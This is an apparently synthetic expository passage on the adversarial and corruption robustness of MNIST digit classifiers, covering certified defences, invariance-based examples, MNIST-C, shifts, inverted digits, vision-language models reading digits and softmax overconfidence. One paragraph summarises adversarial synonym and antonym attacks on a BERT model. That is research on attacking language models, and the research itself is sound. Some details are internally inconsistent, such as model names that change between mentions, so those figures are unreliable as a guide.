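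Smoothing is a poor choice for large L-infinity budgets. A budget of 0.3 allows L2 changes of up to 8.4. Covering changes that large with the L2 guarantee would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 2.2, more than twice the level at which Szegedy and colleagues found digits hardly readable.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate applies to one image, one norm and one maximum size of change. An L-infinity certificate at 0.3 also covers every L2 change of up to 0.3, because no pixel can change by more than 0.3 in either case. It covers a background raised by 0.05 followed by an attack of up to 0.25, since the total change to any pixel is at most 0.3. It doesn't cover a change of 0.31 to a single pixel. An attack of 0.3 on the raised background would need a new proof, as would any new digit.

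The proof may also apply to a slightly different network from the one in use, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers at every step. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) certifies networks as they run, with 32-bit numbers.

The certifying program can contain mistakes too. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a certifier whose code has been proved correct. Its certified accuracy on MNIST was only 0.3 percentage points below the best result from comparable unverified software.

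If an allowed change turns a 3 into what people read as an 8, even a valid certificate guarantees only that the network will still classify the image as a 3.

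## When the digit changes and the answer does not

Changing about 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 can make people read it as a 5. A classifier built to ignore small changes may still answer 3. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example. In the more familiar kind, which they call sensitivity-based, the digit stays the same but the classifier's answer changes.

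In the definitions below, x is an image that the classifier f gets right, x* is the altered image, and O is the digit that people read:

| | Sensitivity-based | Invariance-based |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's answer | Changes: f(x*) ≠ f(x) | Stays the same: f(x*) = f(x) |
| Digit people read | Stays the same: O(x*) = O(x) | Changes: O(x*) ≠ O(x) |

Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy both compare the classifier's answer with the original label, so they count an invariance-based example as a success for the classifier. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case of a classifier that answers 3 to every image. No attack can change its answer, but it is wrong whenever someone redraws a 3 as another digit.

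### Why a single budget can't prevent both failures

Suppose the 3 is purely black and white and 20 pixels tall, with ink in every row. Moving it one pixel sideways changes at least two pixels in each row, so the L0 size of the shift is at least 40. People still read it as a 3, even though redrawing it as a 5 would change only about 20 pixels.

Any L0 budget (a limit on how many pixels may change) large enough to include the shift also includes the 5. A classifier that keeps its answer under every change of up to 40 pixels must therefore get the 5 wrong. With a budget of 15 pixels, it can get the 5 right, but its answer may change when the digit is shifted.

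The same conflict arises in any norm that assigns a larger size to a harmless change than to one that alters the digit. Jacobsen and colleagues give an L2 example using a photograph of a tennis ball. A nearly invisible change to the whole picture measures 24.3, while replacing the ball with a strawberry measures 23.2.

### Making the altered digits

Jacobsen and colleagues wrote an algorithm that redraws digits without consulting any classifier, so the same images can test all of them. For L0 changes, it works like this:

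1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and compare it with training images of other digits. Rotate, shift, slant and resize those images to find the closest match, perhaps a 3.
2. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5.
3. Group the marked pixels into clusters. One cluster might be the left side of the 8, which has to disappear, while another only lengthens the end of a stroke.
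4. Apply every combination of clusters to the original image. Three clusters give eight candidates, including the unchanged 8.
5. Use a network that has learned to generate digits to judge how plausible each candidate is as a 3.

Dropping the unnecessary clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average. The final images differed from the originals by a median of 25 pixels, and each took several minutes to make.

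The simpler L∞ (L-infinity) version picks a suitable target, such as a 7 or a 4 when the original is a 1, and moves every pixel as far towards the target's value as the budget allows. Tramèr and colleagues also tested images that people had altered by hand in a pixel editor.

### What people read

Jacobsen and colleagues showed original and altered digits to 40 people. Everyone labeled 98 of the 100 unaltered digits correctly, and more than 90% did so for the other two. For the L0 images, at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new digit in 48 cases and on the original digit in 34. The other 18 had no clear majority. For the L∞ images, at least 70% agreed on a new digit in 14 cases and on the original in 74, and 12 had no clear majority.

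The success rates that both studies report, 55% and 21%, are somewhat higher, probably because they count the most common answer even when fewer than 70% of viewers chose it. Tramèr and colleagues add the results for handmade images and the larger budget:

| Images | Budget | Share that people read as a new digit |
|---|---|---|
| L0, automated | No fixed limit | 55% |
| L∞, automated | 0.3 | 21% |
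| L∞, handmade | 0.3 | 26% |
| L∞, automated | 0.4 | 37% |
| L∞, handmade | 0.4 | 88% |

The automated method clearly misses many possible changes at 0.4, so its 37% is a poor guide to how many digits someone could redraw.

The increase from 26% to 88% is large for an extra 0.1, but contrast may explain much of it. At 0.3, an added stroke can be at most 30% grey, while a black stroke in the original can fade only to 70% grey, so the added stroke is always less than half as dark. At 0.4, the limits are 40% and 60%, so an added stroke can be two-thirds as dark as an original one.

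### Robust networks against human labels

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L∞ budget of 0.4. It agreed with people on 63% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones. A network that always answered with the original digit would get the same scores, because people still read the original digit in those shares of the images. The certificates were valid, but they guaranteed answers that people considered wrong.

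Jacobsen and colleagues compared six classifiers on only the automated images that people had relabelled. All six got 99% of unaltered digits right. An asterisk marks changes outside the limits that a defence was designed for:

| Classifier | Agreement on L0 images | Agreement on L∞ images, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 54% | 0% |
| ABS | 58% | 0% |
| ABS with rounding | 47% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 56%* | 0% |
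| Adversarially trained, L2 | 27%* | 5%* |
| Network designed to resist L0 changes | 38% | 0%* |

These figures only partly support the trade-off. On the L0 images, the network designed to resist L0 changes did much worse than the undefended network, but ABS and the L∞-trained network did slightly better than it. In the last column, the undefended network also failed every time, and the 5% represents a single image. Tramèr and colleagues give different figures for the undefended network, so comparisons with that row are particularly uncertain.

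A later experiment is easier to interpret because it compares two versions of the same network. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) used the Mądry design and 100 of the handmade images. The ordinary network's labels matched people's labels on 80.0% of the images. After adversarial training, the match rate fell to 57.9%, while accuracy under PGD at 0.3 rose from 0% to 88.9%.

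Rauter and colleagues report 99.9% clean accuracy for the ordinary network, about the same as the record ensemble. That is surprisingly high for a single network of this kind, and test images may have influenced its training. Even if they did, that would not obviously explain the 22-point drop on the redrawn digits.

### Over-robust features

The certified network classified most test digits correctly, even though its perturbation budget was large enough for people to redraw nearly nine in ten as different digits. Its test accuracy could still be high because the test set doesn't contain the redrawn versions. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the problem to over-robust features, which predict the labels in a dataset but stay the same when an image is changed enough to show a different digit.

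One such feature is a brightness threshold of 0.5, which works well on ordinary digits and withstands changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. But people can see a stroke at 40% grey, which the threshold erases. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that become identical when every pixel is rounded at 0.5, so a classifier that rounds its input this way must give both the same answer.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, seem at first to contradict the trade-off. They measured the L∞ distance between every MNIST training image and the nearest training image of a different digit, and found a minimum of 0.737. They also prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the class with the nearest possible example can be perfectly accurate and keep the correct label under every change of up to r. If the training images represented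 all possible digits, this guarantee would hold for changes of up to about 0.37.

However, the proof assumes that the original label stays correct for every change within the budget. People read a different digit in 26% of the handmade images changed by up to 0.3, which is well within that budget. The gap between classes in MNIST therefore exists partly because the dataset lacks images like these. Yang and colleagues show that a classifier can be accurate on MNIST and also keep the same answer near each image, but that answer may not match what people read.

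Over-robust features can explain why robust training rewards too much invariance, but ordinary networks are also too invariant. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* describes how to change the class of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations. It attributes this partly to the cross-entropy loss, which doesn't push a network to use every feature relevant to the class.

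Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, found similar failures in photograph classifiers. They gradually changed a picture of a goose towards a picture of a terrier, choosing changes that barely affected the network's confidence in the label "goose". The final image looked like a dog, but the network still classified it as a goose with high confidence. The method worked on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, with changes far larger than adversarial attacks are usually allowed to make.

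### Is the norm at fault, or the budget?

The evidence is strongest against a budget of 0.4. If people can turn 88% of digits into different digits within that budget, a network that keeps its answer under every allowed change will often be wrong, so higher certified accuracy at 0.4 is not clearly an improvement. The same problem affects far fewer digits at 0.3.

At a smaller budget of 0.1, ink and paper keep most of their contrast, so the digit should rarely change, although the human studies tested only 0.3 and 0.4. Similarly, the 12-pixel budget used to compare ABS with other classifiers is about half the median of 25 changed pixels that the L0 images needed. An ordinary network can fail after nine pixels change. Most failures within these smaller budgets are real mistakes, because the digit is still readable.

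Reducing the perturbation budget solves only part of the problem, because a small budget excludes harmless changes such as a one-pixel shift. Jacobsen and colleagues also found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other, so a budget that is safe for one digit may be too large for another.

Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "robust". *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) distinguishes two definitions. One requires the classifier to label the original image correctly and give the same label to every altered version within the budget, while the other requires the correct label for each altered version. The second definition creates no trade-off, because a classifier that always gave the true label would satisfy it. But it is much harder to test, because someone has to decide the true label of each altered image. The two definitions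 are equivalent when the budget is too small to change the digit.

Even a standard perturbation budget can be too large for some photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a highly robust CIFAR-10 network with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 images that the network got wrong. The team judged that 727 of these no longer fitted their original labels. In 39% of those 727 cases, most of the human labellers made the same "mistake" as the network, so the test penalised the network for changing its answer along with the image.

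The three labellers were a small, unrepresentative group from the research team, and some of the photographs were difficult even before the attack. Still, their average accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the attacked images than on the originals, so the attack made many images harder to recognise.

### Training for both kinds of change

Tramèr and colleagues propose data augmentation as a remedy. More varied training images can make over-robust features less reliable, so a network that depends on them will make more mistakes during training. To make brightness thresholds less reliable, the most direct addition would be digits with faint strokes, because shifting or rotating a digit leaves most of its ink nearly black.

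Rauter and colleagues instead trained on redrawn digits. They first had ten people label 500 automated images, because the algorithm's own labels were unreliable. Training an ordinary network on those labels reduced its clean accuracy to 7.9%. The following results use the human labels:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 0.3 | Agreement on redrawn digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
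| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then redrawn digits | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then redrawn digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary, then both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds together gave the best compromise, but it didn't match the best result in either of the last two columns. Its average result is the best when between 43% and 90% of the altered images are redrawn digits. Results also varied during training, and one intermediate version reached 87% under PGD and 76% on redrawn digits. Those figures are optimistic because that version was chosen by its test scores. Each test used only 100 altered images.

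Another approach avoids collecting human labels by estimating which changes affect an image's meaning. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, using a budget of 16/255, where some attacks visibly change the object. Ordinary adversarial training had 81.1% clean accuracy at 8/255 but 64.9% at 16/255. Their method alternates between two kinds of attack. The network must keep its original answer when the image still looks similar, according to a measure based on human judgments, but its answer can move partway towards a new one when the attack may change the object. Networks trained this way were more robust at both budgets than those trained with the earlier methods they tested.

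The trade-off also appears in text, where changing a meaning automatically is easier than redrawing a digit. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Training it to ignore synonym swaps cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 36% to 11%. But it raised the success rate of antonym attacks, which replace a word with its opposite and succeed if the model keeps its old answer, from 56% to 63%. Chen and colleagues then trained the model to treat synonyms as similar and antonyms as different. Synonym attacks then succeeded about 26% of the time and antonym attacks about 34%. Both rates were lower than after ordinary training, but the model was less resistant to synonym attacks than when it was trained only to ignore synonym swaps.

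## Noise, movement and digits from other sources

A classifier trained on MNIST can misread digits that no attacker has altered. Of the 15 changes tested in MNIST-C, moving the digit away from the centre reduces an ordinary network's accuracy the most.

Mu and Gilmer began with 31 corruptions from earlier research on robustness and image processing. They set the strength of each so that it caused mistakes but left the digit readable, judging readability by eye. They then trained networks on combinations of the 31 to see which corruptions caused similar failures, and kept 15 that were realistic and different from one another.

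The table shows the percentage of digits that each of four classifiers got right. Network A was trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, network B is another adversarially trained network, and ABS is the classifier that redraws each digit.

| Corruption | What it does | Plain network | Network A | Network B | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.2 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| Translation | Moves the digit | 56.3 | 53.8 | 60.4 | 50.2 |
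| Canny edges | Keeps only the outlines of strokes | 67.2 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 62.8 |
| Stripe | Inverts a vertical band in the middle | 91.5 | 62.5 | 80.2 | 24.4 |
| Fog | Adds a patchy haze | 91.7 | 65.2 | 50.1 | 52.1 |
| Zigzag | Draws a zigzag over the digit | 91.8 | 70.1 | 76.0 | 96.2 |
| Motion blur | Smears the image along a line | 93.7 | 93.5 | 92.4 | 82.5 |
| Rotation | Tilts the digit | 93.7 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 91.7 |
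| Glass blur | Shuffles nearby pixels | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.2 | 90.6 |
| Impulse noise | Adds random specks | 95.2 | 57.5 | 55.7 | 97.1 |
| Scale | Resizes the digit | 96.0 | 85.9 | 91.9 | 86.2 |
| Brightness | Brightens the whole image | 97.3 | 44.6 | 10.4 | 98.1 |
| Shear | Slants the digit | 97.7 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 97.5 |
| Spatter | Covers small areas with splotches | 97.8 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 95.2 |
| Dotted line | Draws a dotted line over the digit | 98.1 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 98.5 |
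| Shot noise | Adds grainy noise | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.2 | 97.3 |

The plain network's average accuracy across the 15 corruptions is 90.68%. The published average of 91.21% also includes the clean images. Accuracy is 56.33% on translated images and 67.17% on edge images, and these two corruptions account for more than half of the mistakes on corrupted images. Accuracy on the other 13 averages about 95%. Mu and Gilmer looked at a sample of the mistakes and judged that a person would easily read most of those digits.

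High accuracy on clean digits does not predict high accuracy on MNIST-C. Of the classifiers compared, a capsule network, a design in which units work in small groups, was the most accurate on clean digits, at 99.39%. But it had the lowest average accuracy on MNIST-C, 77.60%, and classified only 16.31% of the foggy digits correctly.

### Why adversarial training makes some corruptions worse

Mu and Gilmer tested three adversarially trained networks, whose average accuracy on corrupted digits ranged from 78.86% to 81.14%. These networks made more than twice as many mistakes as a network trained without adversarial examples. They did about as well as that network on shot noise, blur and slant, so the extra mistakes came mainly from other corruptions.

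Brightness thresholds like those described earlier in the network by Mądry and colleagues would explain much of the pattern, though nobody has shown that network B contains them. Brightening an image raises the value of every blank pixel, and if the background passes the lower threshold, filters that were inactive over most of the image all respond at once. Network B's accuracy on brightened digits is 10.36%, no better than guessing. Fog also lightens the background, and impulse noise turns isolated pixels fully on or off, which no threshold can block.

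ABS has different weaknesses. Brightening the image makes it a worse match for all ten drawings by similar amounts, so the best match usually stays the same. A stripe down the middle is more likely to change the best match, perhaps because it resembles a 1.

The plain network in that comparison had a different design from the adversarially trained ones, so some of the difference could be due to design. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, removed this problem by comparing each robust network with an ordinarily trained copy of the same design. Their averages leave out the clean images:

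| Robust training | Ordinary copy | Robust network | Brightness, ordinary | Brightness, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, L-infinity (Mądry and colleagues) | 86.9% | 75.6% | 88% | 27% |
| Certified, by Wong and colleagues | 74.3% | 68.6% | 34% | 11% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 89.8% | 87.0% | 95% | 72% |

Robust training lowered the average every time, though by much less when the training attacks used the L2 norm.

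The three ordinary copies all got at least 98.8% of clean digits right, but their accuracy on foggy digits was 50%, 23% and 79%, while Mu and Gilmer's plain network reached 91.68%. A new defence tested on MNIST-C can therefore look good or bad depending on which ordinary network it is compared with.

### Training on other corruptions, and on noise

A classifier can learn to handle a corruption by training on it. When Mu and Gilmer continued training their plain network on one corruption at a time, it correctly classified at least 98.58% of digits with that corruption. Training on all 31 corruptions together gave an average accuracy of 98.0%.

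A corruption absent from the training data is a much harder test. Mu and Gilmer trained the network on 30 of the 31 corruptions, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each corruption. Average accuracy on the held-out corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

That small average gain conceals some large changes in both directions:

| Held-out corruption | Trained on clean digits | Trained on the other 30 |
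|---|---|---|
| Translation | 56.33% | 87.39% |
| Canny edges | 67.17% | 73.98% |
| Fog | 91.68% | 96.57% |
| Scale | 96.01% | 85.40% |
| Stripe | 91.47% | 75.36% |

Translation improved most, probably because the corruptions used in training included rotation, resizing and slant, which also move parts of the digit. For the other 14 corruptions in MNIST-C, average accuracy fell slightly, from 93.1% to 92.5%. Training on a variety of corruptions can evidently make a network worse at handling one it wasn't trained on.

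Rusak and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They took the network design of Mądry and colleagues and continued its training on batches that were half clean and half noisy. They made the noisy images by adding a random amount to each pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1. Average accuracy over the 15 corruptions rose from 86.9% to 92.4%, and accuracy on clean images rose from 99.1% to 99.3%.

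They also tried a harsher version, in which a second network learned to produce the noise that was hardest for the classifier. This network generated noise independently for each pixel and kept the total change at a fixed L2 size. They trained the classifier against current and earlier versions of the noise network so that it would still handle old kinds of noise. The result was again 92.4%, so adding the noise network brought no average improvement on MNIST.

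| Corruption | Before noise training | After training on Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 50% | 91% |
| Brightness | 88% | 98% |
| Zigzag | 86% | 96% |
| Canny edges | 72% | 78% |
| Translation | 57% | 56% |

Fog alone accounts for about half of the total gain. This network was already unusually bad at fog, so another design might gain less. Rusak and colleagues also chose the strength of the noise using MNIST-C results, which may make the average a little too high. Noise did not help with translated digits, as expected, because a noisy digit is still in the middle of the image.

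Noise training also gave some protection against deliberate changes. Under PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, it raised accuracy from 55.8% to 73.6%. It also improved accuracy on MNIST-C, which adversarial training reduced, but adversarial training gives far more resistance to attack.

These averages cannot be compared with those in *RECAP*, which uses the name MNIST-C for a different set of 15 corruptions. The two sets share only six corruptions, which do not include translation and edge images, the two that hurt Mu and Gilmer's plain network most. *RECAP* also reports a different measure, the rise in a classifier's error rate on corrupted digits relative to the rise for a reference network called AlexNet. Its own classifier scores 34.1%, meaning that its error rate rises about a third as much as AlexNet's. This measure does not reflect the classifier's error rate on clean digits, which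 is 11.7%.

### When the digit moves

A convolutional network's filters still detect the strokes of a shifted digit, but its fully connected layer has separate weights for each position. Because MNIST's digits are centred, the weights for the outer positions almost always receive blank background during training, so they encode almost nothing about digits.

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) distinguishes full from partial translation invariance. A fully invariant classifier gives the same answer for any pattern and a shifted copy of it, while a partially invariant one does so only for patterns like those it was trained on. Augmentation can provide partial invariance, and on digits it seems to matter more than the design of the network. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compared several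 designs on an expanded version of MNIST and found that training on shifted copies was the most important factor.

Network design still has some effect on robustness. Global average pooling replaces each of the last feature maps with its average, so the final layer no longer receives information about where a feature was. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) finds that this greatly improves resistance to shifts but not to rotation or resizing. Networks that kept the spatial layout were steadier under rotation.

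In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested an MNIST network that used global average pooling. It classified 98.61% of digits correctly when they shifted each one at random by up to three pixels in each direction. To find the worst movement for each digit, they then tried every combination of 31 rotation angles, up to 30 degrees, and 25 shifts within the same three-pixel range. They counted a digit as correct only if the network classified all 775 versions correctly.

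| Training | Unmoved | Random movement | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 89.80% | 70.98% | 26.02% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 98.65% | 88.02% | 34.13% | 72.03% | 1.20% |
| Random movements | 99.53% | 99.35% | 98.66% | 98.23% | 95.79% |
| Worst of ten movements | 99.48% | 99.37% | 99.01% | 98.62% | 97.32% |

Shifting and rotating a digit together reduces accuracy far more than doing either alone. The ordinary network still classifies nine digits in ten correctly under the worst shift and seven in ten under the worst rotation, but only about one in four under the worst combination. A random combination lowers its accuracy by only about five percentage points.

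Adversarial training again made performance worse, particularly on shifted images. One possible reason is that some of the shifts were by one and a half pixels. Shifting an image by a fraction of a pixel requires blending neighbouring pixels, which turns thin strokes grey, and a network that relies on brightness thresholds handles grey badly.

Gradients are a poor way to search for these movements. An attack that followed the gradient for 200 steps left the ordinary network with 79.84% accuracy, while trying ten random movements left it with 73.32%. The loss has large flat regions where the gradient gives no direction. With only three numbers to search, checking a grid is feasible and much more thorough. Testing only with gradients would have overstated the network's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

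On MNIST this weakness is easy to repair. Adding random rotations and shifts to the training raised worst-case accuracy from 26.02% to 95.79% without lowering clean accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues did slightly better by drawing ten random movements of each digit and training on the one with the highest loss, which made training take about six times as long. Worst-case accuracy reached 98.47% when they widened the training movements to 40 degrees and four pixels and classified each image by a vote over the network's predictions for several slightly moved copies. These results also show that the moved digits remained recognisable, since no classifier could score so well if many of them had become ambiguous.

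An even simpler remedy for shifts alone is to recentre the digit before classifying it, as MNIST's creators did. This works for a single digit on a clean background, but there is no such easy fix for photographs. Shifman and Weiss (2024) report in *Lost in Translation* that a one-pixel shift significantly changed how state-of-the-art models represented about 40% of test images.

### Inverted digits

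Inverting an image replaces each pixel value x with 1 − x, which swaps black and white but leaves every stroke in place. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) trained a version of LeNet-5 on ordinary digits and found that its accuracy fell from 99.21% to 34.65% on inverted ones. The network classified far too many of the inverted digits as 4 or 6.

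Inverting an image changes which filters respond. Suppose a filter's weights add up to W and its weighted sum on a patch is s. On the inverted patch, the sum is W − s. Many edge-detecting filters have positive and negative weights that nearly cancel, so W is close to zero and the sum becomes roughly −s. If a filter responded strongly to a stroke's edge, its sum is now negative and the ReLU turns it into zero, while filters that output zero before may now respond.

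When Hosseini and colleagues augmented the training set with shifted and mirrored digits, the problem got worse. Accuracy on ordinary digits stayed about the same (99.25%), but accuracy on inverted digits dropped to 12.38%. They repeated the experiment several times with similar results. In Mu and Gilmer's test, training on other changes similarly lowered accuracy on striped digits, which were unfamiliar to the classifier.

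Hosseini and colleagues conclude that networks trained in the usual way don't learn the structure of the objects they classify. A later result suggests a narrower explanation. *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* (2021) adds fixed filters modelled on cells in the eye. Some respond to a light spot on a dark background and others to a dark spot on a light one, so when the image is inverted the two kinds swap roles:

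| Network | Ordinary digits | Inverted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 29.0% |
| With both kinds of filter | 99.1% | 93.9% |

Neither network was trained on inverted digits. The ordinary network had apparently learned the shapes well enough, but only for one arrangement of light and dark. Its results on inverted digits also varied widely over six training runs, with a standard deviation of about ten points, so no single figure describes them well.

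Hosseini and colleagues tested ten people on traffic signs, but not on inverted digits. The participants correctly classified 98.48% of the normal colour images and 97.31% of the negatives. The accuracy of a network trained on the same signs fell from 98.54% on the normal images to 12.66% on the negatives.

### Digits from other sources

New handwriting usually differs from MNIST in several ways at once. Even switching from digits written by census workers to digits written by students quadrupled the error rate of Grother's classifier. Researchers also test such changes with three collections that differ more from MNIST. USPS contains digits from US mail, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and MNIST-M places MNIST digits on photographic backgrounds.

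The corruption results suggest how MNIST classifiers would fail on digits from other sources. A postal digit may fill a different part of the frame, which matters for a network that depends on strokes being in particular positions. House numbers can be light on dark or dark on light, so some would cause the inversion problem. Their images can also contain colour, shadows and parts of neighbouring digits. A photographic background replaces the blank paper around every MNIST digit, which should most affect networks that rely on brightness thresholds.

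Preprocessing can remove some of these differences. Anyone who photographs ink on white paper has to invert the image, because MNIST stores ink as high values and blank paper as zero. Cropping, resizing and centring the digit as MNIST's creators did should also help. Differences in the handwriting itself remain, and the classifier needs new training examples to handle them.

Adapting a classifier to a new source can reduce its accuracy on the old one. Hosseini and colleagues trained a network on ordinary digits, then continued training it on inverted digits only. As they used more inverted digits, its accuracy on those improved but its accuracy on ordinary digits declined. Starting from the trained network worked better than starting from random weights when they had few inverted examples, but the advantage shrank as they added more. Mixing old and new images avoids much of the loss on the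 old source, at least for artificial changes. Mu and Gilmer's network still classified 99.06% of clean digits correctly after training on all 31 corruptions.

### General models that read digits

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can classify a digit without being trained specifically for MNIST. The user shows the model an image and asks which digit it is. The training data may still include MNIST, since the images have been freely available online for decades.

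Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026), in *MYOPIA*, tested three such models on 1,000 MNIST images, 100 of each digit. They also tested CLIP, an older model that scores how well an image matches a caption such as "a photo of a [class name]". Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *MNIST-PRO*, tested newer models on 100 images. They enlarged each image to 224 by 224 pixels and converted it to black ink on white, with no grey.

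| Model | Accuracy | Digits | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 100 | Toh and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98% | 100 | Toh and colleagues |
| Claude 5 Fable | 95% | 100 | Toh and colleagues |
| Qwen-VL Max | 94.4% | 1,000 | Mesabah and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 1,000 | Mesabah and colleagues |
| GLM-4.6V | 91% | 100 | Toh and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88% | 100 | Toh and colleagues |
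| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83% | 100 | Toh and colleagues |
| LLaMA 3.2 11B | 59.3% | 1,000 | Mesabah and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 21.6% | 1,000 | Mesabah and colleagues |

With 100 digits, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for an accuracy of 95% and 7 for an accuracy of 83%, so the order of the top few models could be due to chance. The two groups' figures also aren't directly comparable, because Toh and colleagues' processing turned faint grey edges into solid ink, which thickens strokes and could close small loops.

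Most of these models classify digits less accurately than LeNet-5 did in 1998 with 60,000 parameters. The comparison is a little unfair, because LeNet-5 was trained on 60,000 labelled examples in exactly the right format. Still, a model that recognises photographs well may not recognise digits well. CLIP classified 89.0% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly in the same study.

How the question is asked also matters. Mesabah and colleagues replaced the single question with a short series that narrowed down the possible digits by asking about features such as the number of loops. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 34.6%, partly because a single wrong answer ruled out the correct digit for good. GPT-4o was also worse at identifying a digit's features from its image than from its name, answering 63% of these questions correctly when given the image and 80% when given the name.

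Toh and colleagues found a similar drop when models could see only part of the digit at a time, through a window 64 pixels square that they moved around before answering. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 75%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 99% to 53%. In one version of the test, the models could not look back at earlier views and had to rely on written notes. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 47% of the digits right in this version, but 89% when the researchers assembled the same views into one picture and asked again, so it had usually seen enough to identify the digit but had failed to combine the views.

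## Images that are not digits, and the confidence score

A ten-way classifier has no output for "not a digit", because softmax always divides a total probability of 100% among the ten digits. Researchers usually treat the largest of the ten probabilities as the classifier's confidence. It can't fall below 10%, which is its value when all ten scores are equal.

Confidence depends only on the differences between the scores. If the digit 3 has a score of 3 and the other nine digits have scores of 0, the confidence is 69%. It is also 69% if the digit 3 has a score of −7 and the others have scores of −10. A network might give every digit a low score because the image resembles none of them, but softmax would discard that information.

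Multiplying the scores does change the confidence:

| Score for 3 | Each of the other nine scores | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 69% |
| 6 (doubled) | 0 | 97.8% |
| 9 (tripled) | 0 | 99.9% |

The classifier has no more evidence in the last row than in the first. Training encourages large scores, because a network that already classifies every training image correctly can still lower its cross-entropy loss by increasing them. A penalty on large weights reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

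### Unrecognisable images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched for images that a LeNet with a 0.94% test error would confidently classify as digits. They started from random static and changed some pixels at random. They kept a new image as the best for a digit if the network gave it a higher confidence for that digit than any earlier image. In fewer than 50 rounds, every search produced images for all ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence, though they still looked like static to a person.

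A second search built images from regular patterns instead of separate pixels. These also reached 99.99% confidence, and some had recognisable features. Images classified as 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those classified as 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Such features help to tell one digit from another, but an image can have them without being a digit. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns only the boundaries between classes, so the region it assigns to a digit can be far larger than the area that digit's training examples occupy.

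A second network, trained from different random weights, gave the same digit as the first for about 46% of the patterns, and for 27% both networks were at least 99% confident.

Adversarial training doesn't stop a network from giving high confidence to images that aren't digits. Schott and colleagues started from noise and followed the gradient to raise the predicted probability of a 1. Both a standard convolutional network and the adversarially trained Mądry network gave more than 90% confidence to images that people couldn't recognise. ABS, the classifier that redraws each digit, did not give such images high confidence.

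ABS also uses a modified softmax, which adds a constant η to the exponential of each score. Suppose no drawing matches the image well, so the exponentials are 0.02 for a 1 and 0.001 for each other digit. Ordinary softmax gives the 1 a probability of 69%. With η = 1, the probability is 1.02/10.029, or about 10%. A good match produces an exponential far larger than η, so the constant makes little difference. Schott and colleagues tried the same change on ordinary convolutional networks, but it didn't help with unrecognisable images, probably because those networks can produce large scores for images that look nothing like digits.

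### Why confidence grows far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that overconfidence is built into ReLU networks. If someone takes almost any input x and multiplies all its values by a growing number α, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100%. The proof has four steps:

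1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves a region can't return to it. Beyond some value of α, the path must therefore stay in a single region.
2. In that region, the score for each digit k follows a straight line, α · s_k + c_k.
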